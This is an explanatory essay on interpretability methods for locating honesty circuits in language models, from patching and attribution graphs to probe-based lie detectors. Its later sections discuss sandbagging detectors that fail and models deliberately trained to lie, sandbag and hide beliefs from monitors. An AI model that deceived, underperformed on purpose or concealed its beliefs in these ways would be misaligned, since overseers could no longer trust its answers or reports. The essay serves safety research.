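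It is unclear how much of this carries over to honesty. Features get high output scores for promoting recognisable words, such as "hair" or "baseball", but no particular words mark a lie. The same sentence, such as "I am a snail", can be true from one speaker and a lie from another. Filtering might therefore keep a feature that makes the model write the word "honestly" and throw out one that affects whether it is honest. Arad and colleagues also found that features in the middle layers, where most people look for honesty, tend to have low input and output scores. Jørgensen and Hansen's method doesn't have to depend on particular words if researchers drop the output filter. But to find an honesty feature with it, they would need a large set of correctly labelled lies, which they had hoped SAEs would make unnecessary.

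## How does one get from a direction to a circuit?

A direction at layer 40 of an 80-layer model describes the computation at only one point. Suppose the projection onto it is high whenever the model is about to tell a buyer that worn brakes are fine. Heads and MLPs in the first 40 layers must have written that signal, and if it affects the answer, something in the last 40 layers must read it. Finding the circuit requires identifying the components that write and read the signal and showing how they connect.

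### Adding up what each component writes

The projection onto a direction *d* is a sum with one term, c · d, for each component's output *c*, so sorting these terms gives a first list of writers. The same arithmetic works at the model's output, because each token's logit is roughly the projection of the final residual stream onto a vector *u* that belongs to that token. *Direct logit attribution* uses this to measure how far a component favours one answer over another:

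DLA(c) = c · (u(fine) − u(worn))

This estimate is approximate because the model rescales the residual stream just before this step. Wang and colleagues ignored the rescaling in GPT-2 small after finding that approximating it gave similar results. The more a name mover head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81.

When a model lies that the brakes are fine, direct logit attribution would pick out the components that contribute to the output "fine". Those components may do the same when the brakes really are fine, so they aren't necessarily the ones that determine whether the model lies.

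Both calculations also miss any component that works through another one. Take the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and two attention heads. Head B, in an earlier layer, writes (4, −3), and head A writes (3, 4). Their projections are:

- A: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5
- B: 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0

B contributes nothing directly, but it affects the total because A reads what B wrote. When a researcher removes B, A writes only (0.6, 0.8), which projects to 1, and the total falls by 4, from 5 to 1. If *d* stood for "about to mislead", B might be the head that picks up the prospect of a sale, and a researcher who only sorted heads by their projections would miss it.

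### Patching one component at a time

Activation patching would find B. Given a number *M* that summarises the behaviour, such as a difference between two logits or the projection onto *d*, the researcher swaps in one component's activation from a contrasting prompt and records the change:

effect(c) = M(run with c patched) − M(run)

There are two ways to do this. The researcher can put a head's activation from the lying run into the honest run, or take it out of the lying run by substituting the honest one. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that these measure different things:

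loss from taking c out = gain from putting c in + interaction

The interaction term measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model, and it can be large. For one name mover head in GPT-2 small, putting its normal activation into a run without the relevant names raised the logit gap by 2.575, the most of any head. Taking it out of a normal run lowered the gap by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. They had almost no effect when put in alone, because their signal is useful only if other heads are active too.

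Testing heads one at a time would similarly make some seem unimportant, such as a head put in alone that produces a lie only when another head supplies a motive, or a head taken out alone whose work others can take over. Researchers also can't calculate the effect of a group of heads by adding up their individual effects. On the 1,000 prompt pairs that Vaidvanathan and colleagues used, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit gap by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help while it is intact but push towards the wrong name once it is ablated.

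### Patching one path at a time

Activation patching reveals that B matters, but not that it matters through A. *Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes B's output only where A receives it:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store what every head writes.
2. Run the original prompt again with B's output from the other prompt, holding the other heads at their stored values. Record what A would now receive.
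3. Run the original prompt once more, give A that input, let everything after A respond normally, and measure *M*.

If the other prompt switches B off, the direct path from B to the projection has an effect of 0, and the path through A has an effect of −4.

An attention head can receive a signal through its *queries*, *keys* or *values*. The queries and keys together determine which tokens it attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. Wang and colleagues worked back from the logits to the name movers, then from the name movers' queries to the S-inhibition heads, and then from those heads' values to the heads that detect the repeated name. They found that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of "John", and that the name itself matters less.

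A decision to mislead could take the same form. Suppose the context contains both "the brakes are worn" and "buyers like to hear that the brakes are fine", and an attention head copies its answer from one of them. The decision would then enter through the head's queries, as a signal about which sentence to attend to. A researcher who searched only for a representation of "false" might miss it.

### A fast approximation and its errors

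Each patch needs its own run of the model, and a 32-billion-parameter model has tens of thousands of neurons in every layer. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. It takes the gradient of *M*, which measures how *M* responds to a tiny change in an activation *a*, and multiplies it by the full change δ that the patch would make:

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. It extrapolates linearly from the effect of a tiny change, which is a poor approximation for anything that works like a switch. Suppose a head's attention to a sentence is σ(*z*), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and the patch raises *z* from −6 to 6. Attention goes from almost 0 to almost 1, a change of 0.995. But the curve is nearly flat at −6, so attribution patching predicts a change of 0.03. If something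 like a switch determines whether a model tells the truth or lies, attribution patching could miss it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch, not to the patched component's own nonlinearity. They correct for it by adding the next term of the expansion:

corrected effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient itself changes. The correction needs only one more backward pass, because nobody has to compute the whole of *H*. In the switch example it raises the estimate to 0.21, which is still poor. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each of them gives 0.99.

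Their results on real models were uneven. The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia 410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

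The correction can affect whether a component is included in the circuit. In GPT-2, a known duplicate token head ranked 7th in importance by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, outside Zhang and Wang's cutoff of 20 heads for the circuit. The correction moved it up to 12th.

It helps least with recalling facts, which is a drawback for studying lies. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) present a later method that does better there in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They noticed that attribution patching tends to misjudge the same component in the same way on different prompts of one task. They measured the error exactly on a few prompts and used it to correct the rest, which cut the error in components' average effects on fact recall by 75 to 79%. They warn that accurate scores for separate components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, as one would expect,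 since heads interact.

### Circuits made of features

An attention head can do many unrelated things, so a circuit of heads may be hard to interpret even when it is correct. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE features instead. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model. Each activation is then a sum of features plus an error term, and these features and error terms are the nodes of the circuit. They estimated each node's effect with *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient over ten points between the two activations, and kept the nodes whose effect was above a threshold. They chose the connections between nodes in a similar way.

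The main task was making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". In the circuit found for this task, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the start of the clause between the subject and the verb, and help move the singular or plural information to the end of that clause. A last group promotes the matching verb forms.

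SAE features describe the stream before and after an MLP, but not what the MLP did in between. A *transcoder* does describe this, because it reads the MLP's input and predicts its output through a sparse set of features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used *cross-layer* transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If aᵏ stands for the feature strengths at layer *k*, and xᵏ for the residual stream there, then

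aᵏ = JumpReLU(Eᵏ xᵏ)

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = Σₖ≤ℓ Dᵏ→ℓ aᵏ

The matrix *E* computes feature strengths from the model's activations, JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero, and the matrix *D* converts the results into predictions of the MLPs' outputs. Substituting these predictions for all the MLPs' outputs gives a *replacement model*. The best one for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

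That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so they build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run, and add an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction is inaccurate. The local model then reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, but this is not evidence that the features explain the output, because the error nodes supply whatever the features leave out.

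With everything else frozen, features influence one another linearly. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

A(s→t) = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the edges into *t* add up to its total input before the threshold. The resulting *attribution graph* traces one output token back to the prompt. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which keeps about 80% of the behaviour it explained.

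### What the simplifications could hide

Freezing attention probably matters most for honesty. An attribution graph shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the head attended there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picks "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but left out the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. If a model deliberately picked "(C) 1865", its graph could likewise leave out the step in which it chose to mislead. *CLT-Forge* (March 2026) describes a software library for building these graphs. The library still freezes attention, and the paper lists removing this restriction as an important next step.

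Error nodes have outputs but no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from. Transcoders have trouble with unusual text and with signals too weak to be worth a feature. A model's representation that its own statement is false could be such a weak signal.

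The graphs also omit inactive features. Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to ask why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph has no nodes for them. Similarly, if a model lies because something has suppressed a tendency to disclose, the graph would omit the most important node. Comparing the prompt with a similar one on which the model is honest may reveal the missing feature.

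Finally, the transcoder may reach the right output in a different way from the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that such a graph primarily explains the substitute model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes inside the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over the following layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tried cross-layer transcoders on a task for which *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) had already found a circuit by path patching. The model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The neurons in the known circuit promote years after the starting year, whatever it is. The most influential transcoder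 feature promoted large numbers largely regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Other features may compensate, but the mechanism the transcoder shows differs from the one found in the neurons.

### Do circuits need learned features?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building circuits from the model's own neurons, which need no transcoder and leave no error term. The usual objection is that neuron circuits are far too big. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia's performance on verb agreement, while fewer than 100 SAE features explained most of it.

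Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the gap came largely from what was counted as a neuron. Earlier work had counted the individual numbers in an MLP's output vector. Using the activations of the units inside the MLP, before the MLP mixes them together, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that freezes attention and other nonlinearities while computing the gradient. On Llama 3.1 8B, around 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect circuit, about as small and as faithful as the SAE circuits. RelP simplifies the model to choose neurons, but Arora and colleagues tested the chosen neurons in the unmodified model.

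They also traced how Llama works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially clear descriptions, in six groups including "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. One "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

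Arora and colleagues' method works without paired prompts, which helps because nobody can write a matching honest version of every natural lie. But 257 neurons are a lot to interpret for a question with a one-word answer, and they admit that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to read easily. Their results therefore show only that claims for SAEs or transcoders should include a comparison with neurons, not that these tools are useless for honesty.

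### Measuring a circuit

The claim that 200 neurons are enough rests on two scores. Let m(C) be the model's average performance when researchers replace everything outside the circuit *C* with its average activation, m(M) the performance of the full model, and m(∅) the performance when they replace everything. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

*Completeness* is the same fraction with the circuit replaced and the rest of the model left intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit can do the task.

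Faithfulness and completeness scores are both necessary. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for lying about the brakes, either of which is sufficient. A circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because the model lies just as well without that circuit. Wang and colleagues use "completeness" for a stricter test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model. A simpler version of their circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was about as faithful as the full circuit but failed this test more easily.

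A circuit's size matters as well as its faithfulness, since the whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself. In practice, researchers accept lower faithfulness to get a circuit they can read. The circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated for "The athlete that the managers like" has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance. A circuit for honesty could be just as readable and leave out most of what determines whether the model lies. Even a high faithfulness score would not show that the circuit is about honesty, because that depends on the prompts.

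### The comparison decides what the circuit is for

Patching can find only parts whose activations differ between the two prompts. If an activation is the same in both, δ is zero, and so is the measured effect. The choice of prompts therefore decides what the circuit is a circuit of. For the used car, a researcher might try:

| What changes | What stays the same | What the search can find |
|---|---|---|
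| The instruction: be honest, or sell at any cost | The brakes are worn | Parts that read the instruction or act on it |
| The brakes: worn or fine | The seller is honest | Ordinary recall of the report |
| The brakes: worn or fine | The seller says "fine" either way | Nothing in the answer itself, but possibly the parts that represent it as false |

In the last comparison the words are identical, so the logits of the answer can't serve as the measure *M*. The projection onto a direction could still differ, so a direction is useful here. The first comparison is the easiest to set up, but it can't distinguish a circuit for lying from one for following instructions.

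The same problem affects the averages used in ablation. If a researcher averages activations over prompts that all instruct the model to lie, the average still encodes that instruction. The parts of the model that process the instruction will seem unnecessary, because replacing their activations with the average barely changes the output. Wang and colleagues avoided the equivalent mistake by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names.

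Very similar prompts make the measurements cleaner but hide more of what the model does. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the two names in each sentence, putting a head in and taking it out gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.51 when they used three unrelated names. But a name is still repeated after the swap, and all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26, including one that had ranked second with the unrelated names. A pair of prompts that differ in one word of the instruction could likewise give a neat circuit that omits whatever the model does in both cases, such as working out what the buyer already believes.

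### Where long answers defeat these methods

All of these measurements require choosing a single number to explain. For a one-token answer, the difference between two logits is enough. When the seller praises the engine and never mentions the brakes, every word is true, so there is no honest word to compare it with, and the honest alternative is a different reply.

The influence may also be spread too thinly across tokens to notice. Suppose something in the model makes the more misleading wording 10% more likely at each of 50 tokens. The whole misleading reply becomes about 117 times as likely (1.1⁵⁰). But each attribution graph covers only one token, and pruning would probably remove such a weak influence from all 50 graphs.

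Earlier words also cause later ones. Once the model has written "They're fine", that sentence is part of its context, and a graph for a later reassurance may only lead back to it. Gradients can't trace the original choice any further, because they can't pass through the step where the model selects a word. Patching an early token and letting the model continue doesn't solve the problem, because the model may write a different reply, and the twentieth tokens of the two replies then don't correspond. For text without a fixed template, Marks and colleagues add up each feature's effects over all positions, which avoids having to match tokens but discards the order of those effects. Zhang and Wang's correction covers only changes to a single token so far.

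A direction partly gets around this. The researcher can run the model on a finished reply, project the residual stream onto the direction at every token, and trace back from the tokens where the projection jumps. This requires neither a correct answer nor a second reply. It works only if the direction tracks the decision to mislead, rather than the wording or the persona, and if that decision shows up as a jump. When a seller doesn't mention the brakes, the projection may instead be slightly raised throughout the reply.

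## What evidence would establish a circuit for honesty?

A circuit search almost always returns a circuit, even if the direction tracks wording or obedience rather than honesty, because patching will rank some heads above others given any direction and pair of prompts. Suppose researchers have a candidate circuit for the used-car seller, made up of a few attention heads in the middle layers that seem to determine whether the model misleads the buyer. They could run the following tests on these heads, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

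| Test | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read honesty from the heads | The information is there | Whether the model uses it |
| Changing the heads changes whether the model is honest | The heads can affect honesty | Whether they normally do, and whether the change just breaks something |
| The change spares knowledge and fluency | The effect isn't mere damage | How much of the behaviour the heads account for |
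| The heads are needed and enough | They carry the behaviour on these prompts | Whether researchers are right about what they compute |
| The result holds for new kinds of lie | The heads aren't specific to one type of prompt | Kinds of lie nobody tried |
| Researchers correctly predict behaviour they haven't seen | They understand something about what the heads do | Cases the predictions didn't cover |
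| The model has no other route to a lie | It can't lie without the heads | Nothing, but no finite set of experiments can show it |

The order isn't strict. A probe might work on many new kinds of lie even though the model never uses what it reads.

### What a probe reads and what the answer depends on

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between reading and changing. They took a truth probe with direction *w* and split its reading into contributions from SAE features:

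w · h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Here *fᵢ* is how active a feature is and w · dᵢ is how closely its direction aligns with the probe. A feature with alignment 0.9 and activation 0 contributes nothing, while one with alignment 0.3 and activation 5 contributes 1.5. A researcher who looked only at alignment would pick the first and miss the second.

Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements "True" or "False". The probe, built with Bürger's method at layer 20, distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the 16,384 features of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) by their alignment with the probe, then separately by how sensitive the gap between the "True" and "False" logits was to each feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but this still means that the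 probe and the answer depend on largely different features.

They then ablated features and counted how often the answer flipped. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Sets of the same size that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. The gap was smaller on statements that weren't used for the ranking, where features high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, those high only on the probe's list flipped 8.5%, and random features still flipped 1%.

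A further comparison used 16 features per set and averaged over five runs:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading three times as much as the features on both lists did, but flipped half as many answers. The top row is more encouraging because it shows that a probe can help researchers find features that affect answers if they also consider how active the features are. The effect of the features on both lists peaked at 31% with 96 features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

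The probe's direction separates true from false almost perfectly and affects what the model answers, but removing it entirely flipped only 18.1% of answers. Probe coefficients also overstate the size of effects. For the features that Guo and colleagues selected by probe coefficient, the coefficients were typically more than a hundred times larger than the effects measured by steering slightly.

### A changed answer is not an honest one

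The flips in Gemma made the model slightly better at deceiving, not more honest. The model was instructed to answer incorrectly, and removing 16 of the features on both lists changed its answers to 90 of 800 statements, 86 from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 flips replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Tiwari and colleagues explain that these features carry evidence for "True", so removing them favours "False" whatever the facts are. Part of the imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" 710 times and had few "False" answers to flip. But removing the features still flipped 12% of the "True" answers and only 4% of the "False" ones. They present the result as control over the output, not a restoration of honesty, and they tested only one model, one layer and one SAE.

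An intervention that restores honesty has to change the answer in different ways depending on the facts. If the car's brakes are worn, the seller should switch from "fine" to "worn". If the brakes are in good order and the seller has been told to criticize the car, the seller should switch from "worn" to "fine". An intervention that only makes the word "worn" more likely would pass the first test and fail the second, so a researcher who ran only the first would wrongly report a circuit for honesty.

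The ablation also has to leave the model's knowledge and fluency intact. After the ablations in Gemma, every output was still a valid "True" or "False", which rules out gibberish but not a loss of factual knowledge. To test for that loss in the car seller example, researchers could remove the heads and ask about the brakes in a prompt that gives no reason to mislead. They could also check that the model can still write a story about a crooked dealer, since a model that has lost the concept of deception might stop lying for that reason alone.

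### When a patch opens a dormant route

A patch can also work by creating a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values and outputs a weighted sum of them:

h = (x, 0, x),  output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

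The signal travels through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run where it was 5, but only along the direction midway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ along this direction because h₁ differs. The patch spreads that difference evenly over h₁ and h₂, so the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ instead would also have given 5. The researcher would conclude that the direction carries the signal, although the network never sends anything along h₂.

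Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They searched the activations inside an MLP layer for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes little. Patching along the best direction reduced the logit gap by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the gap. They even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. It reduced the gap by 140.7%, and by 127.5% without the part that the name mover heads can't read. A reduction of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name.

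In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that this is an illusion. They show that the check would reject even h₃ in the small network, because removing the part of h₃ that the output weights ignore eliminates 80% of its effect. They also note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this last point. They argue that several components usually share a signal, so one that moves the logit gap by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

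If patching a whole layer has no effect but patching one direction inside it has a large effect, the direction probably doesn't reflect what the layer normally contributes. Wu and colleagues are right that this check can't settle the matter alone. Directions that researchers find by optimising for an effect on the answer are the most prone to this problem, because a direction that makes a model confess could do so through a route that plays no part when the model is honest by itself. The problem is less likely in the residual stream than inside an MLP, because everything a layer adds at a token has to pass through the residual stream.

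### Needed and enough

Taking the heads' contribution out of a lying run tests whether they are needed, and putting it into an honest run tests whether they are enough. When the candidate is a set of features, the part of each activation that the features miss may be doing the work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give scores that take this into account. Let *a* be the activation, *â* the part the features describe, *ā* the average activation, and *m* the average logit gap when the model runs with the activation in brackets. Then

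sufficiency = m(â) / m(a)

necessity = 1 − |m(ā + a − â) − m(ā)| / |m(a) − m(ā)|

The term ā + a − â keeps only the part of the activations that the features missed, added to the average. If the gap is normally 4, falls to 1 with average activations, and is 2 when the missed part is added back, then the missed part restores (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or a third, of the lost gap. Necessity is therefore 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

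On the indirect-object task, some newer kinds of SAE gave nearly as much control over the model as features computed from labels. Those labels recorded which name was the subject, which was the indirect object and which came first. Makelov and colleagues tried other sets of labels, but none worked better. They knew to use these labels because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the circuit, whereas nobody has such a list for honesty.

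### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can find heads that are both needed and enough and still be wrong about what the heads compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is a stricter test, from an AI safety research organisation, and it treats an explanation as a claim about which activations can be swapped without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the explanation is that one head tells later layers only whether the seller means to mislead. Then its output for the used car should be interchangeable with its output for any other seller who means to mislead, such as one hiding damp in a house. The test goes like this:

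1. State what information each part of the circuit carries.
2. Replace each part's activation with one from a random prompt that matches on that information.
3. Replace the activations of everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant with ones from unrelated prompts.
4. Measure whether the model still behaves the same way.

If the head also carries the topic, the seller may start reassuring the buyer about the walls, which would show that the explanation is wrong. Ordinary ablation wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it shows only that the head affects the output.

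Causal scrubbing has limits. An explanation that treats every detail as important permits no swaps, so it passes automatically without explaining anything. A wrong explanation can also pass if its errors cancel, for example when one wrong swap makes a lie more likely and another makes it less likely. The test can't distinguish between two explanations that have different internal steps but permit the same swaps. For honesty, the worst difficulty is in step 2, where someone has to know on which prompts the seller means to mislead. This is easy when the prompt contains an instruction to lie, but otherwise it is usually what the researchers are trying to find out.

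### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes many tests may not be the only one that would pass them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such circuits are unique, using networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Lying has the same structure, with belief and affirmation as the two inputs.

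They found 85 circuits in this network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each had more than 500 interpretations as a series of logic gates, all consistent with its activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 places that matched perfectly, with some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the sparsest circuit also failed to identify a single explanation.

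These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, and language models do many things at once. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

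Several explanations of an honesty circuit can fit the same data but make different predictions about new cases. On a set of instructed lies, for example, "these heads compare belief with assertion" and "these heads detect an instruction to lie" may fit equally well, but a monitor that watches the heads would catch an uninstructed lie only if the first explanation is right. Having several explanations can therefore be a problem even for people who would accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the model.

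### Weak controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts this as a warning and reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with randomly set weights. A probe on the activations could predict, better than chance, whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, so the probe must have relied on information about the words that survived the random processing.

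An easy control is to repeat the whole analysis on a copy of the model with some or all layers randomised, or on a partly trained version. If an "honesty probe" does nearly as well on the random copy, its accuracy comes mostly from the input text rather than what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a minimal test, because beating a random network doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

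The choice of honest examples can inflate a detector's score even more. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) tested detectors of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The detectors were probes on embeddings, vectors that summarise a text. They caught 89% of cases when the test mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model, because the probes had learned to identify which model wrote the text.

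A wrongly set threshold can also inflate a probe's measured performance. When Cooney and colleagues repeated Goldowsky-Dill's work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies, compared with the 95% or more first reported.

### New kinds of lie and advance predictions

Detecting new examples of familiar lies is much easier than detecting new kinds of lie. Researchers at Anthropic collected lies from open-weight models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but was about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. EleutherAI tested five linear probes for a lie-detection contest, and each ranked honest replies as more likely to be lies than the actual lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

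Those experiments tested detection. To test a circuit, researchers would use one kind of lie, such as instructed lies about facts, to choose the attention heads, and then keep that choice fixed. They would remove the same heads while the model was concealing an insider trade or flattering a customer. If the model became honest there too, the wording of the original prompts would be a much less plausible explanation for the effect.

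Prediction is a harder test, because the researchers have to say in advance what the model will do. If the heads respond to the prospect of a sale, telling the seller that the car is already sold should make it honest about the brakes, while telling it that the buyer is a mechanic should make no difference. But anyone might guess this without looking inside the model, so the researchers' predictions have to be more accurate than those of someone who has only read the conversation.

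Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt to see what changes. They then had AI agents predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. A traced honesty circuit might do better than these tools, but its supporters would have to show that with the same comparison.

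### Models with a known answer

If researchers search an ordinary model and find no circuit for lying, they can't tell whether the method failed or the model wasn't lying. They need models that they know are lying, which usually means training a model to lie. But training a model to say that the sky is green may instead make it believe that, or just teach it to repeat the sentence automatically.

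Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of publicly available models trained to hide something. In most families, they found little evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it said. So they trained 13 models to lie, starting from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. Some invent academic citations or avoid helping with anything that might harm animals. Others do badly at maths questions in English, or secretly believe that the user is male or female. Each model reasons about its secret in writing, then denies it in its reply.

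The models had been trained on this written reasoning, so the reasoning alone was weak evidence of belief. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested some of the models on new tasks that depend on the belief without asking about it. For example, they asked for "Yesterday I went to the bakery" to be translated into French, where the verb's ending depends on the speaker's gender. The models with a gender secret acted on the belief in 60% of such cases for one Qwen version and 78% for the other. The maths models mentioned sandbagging in their reasoning on 94% of new questions. An earlier model that was supposed to believe the user was female had assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

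They compared four detectors. The first was a language model that read the suspect model's reasoning and reply. The second was Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-pair probe. The third, the "did you lie?" probe, read the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question. The fourth asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the reply and looked for a pattern in the answer probabilities. The trivia tests used prompts that told or encouraged the model to lie, and covered 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on the more capable models in these tests. The three that don't read the reasoning did much worse on the trained liars. Balanced accuracy in this table is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

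| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but a threshold set on ordinary text was nearly useless. The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training, the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so the training seems to have weakened it. The other two were near chance even then, which suggests that they can't detect this kind of concealment at all. The FIBS probes, which were trained on far more varied data, did much better on models trained to lie, so these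 scores reflect the detectors and not a limit on what activations contain.

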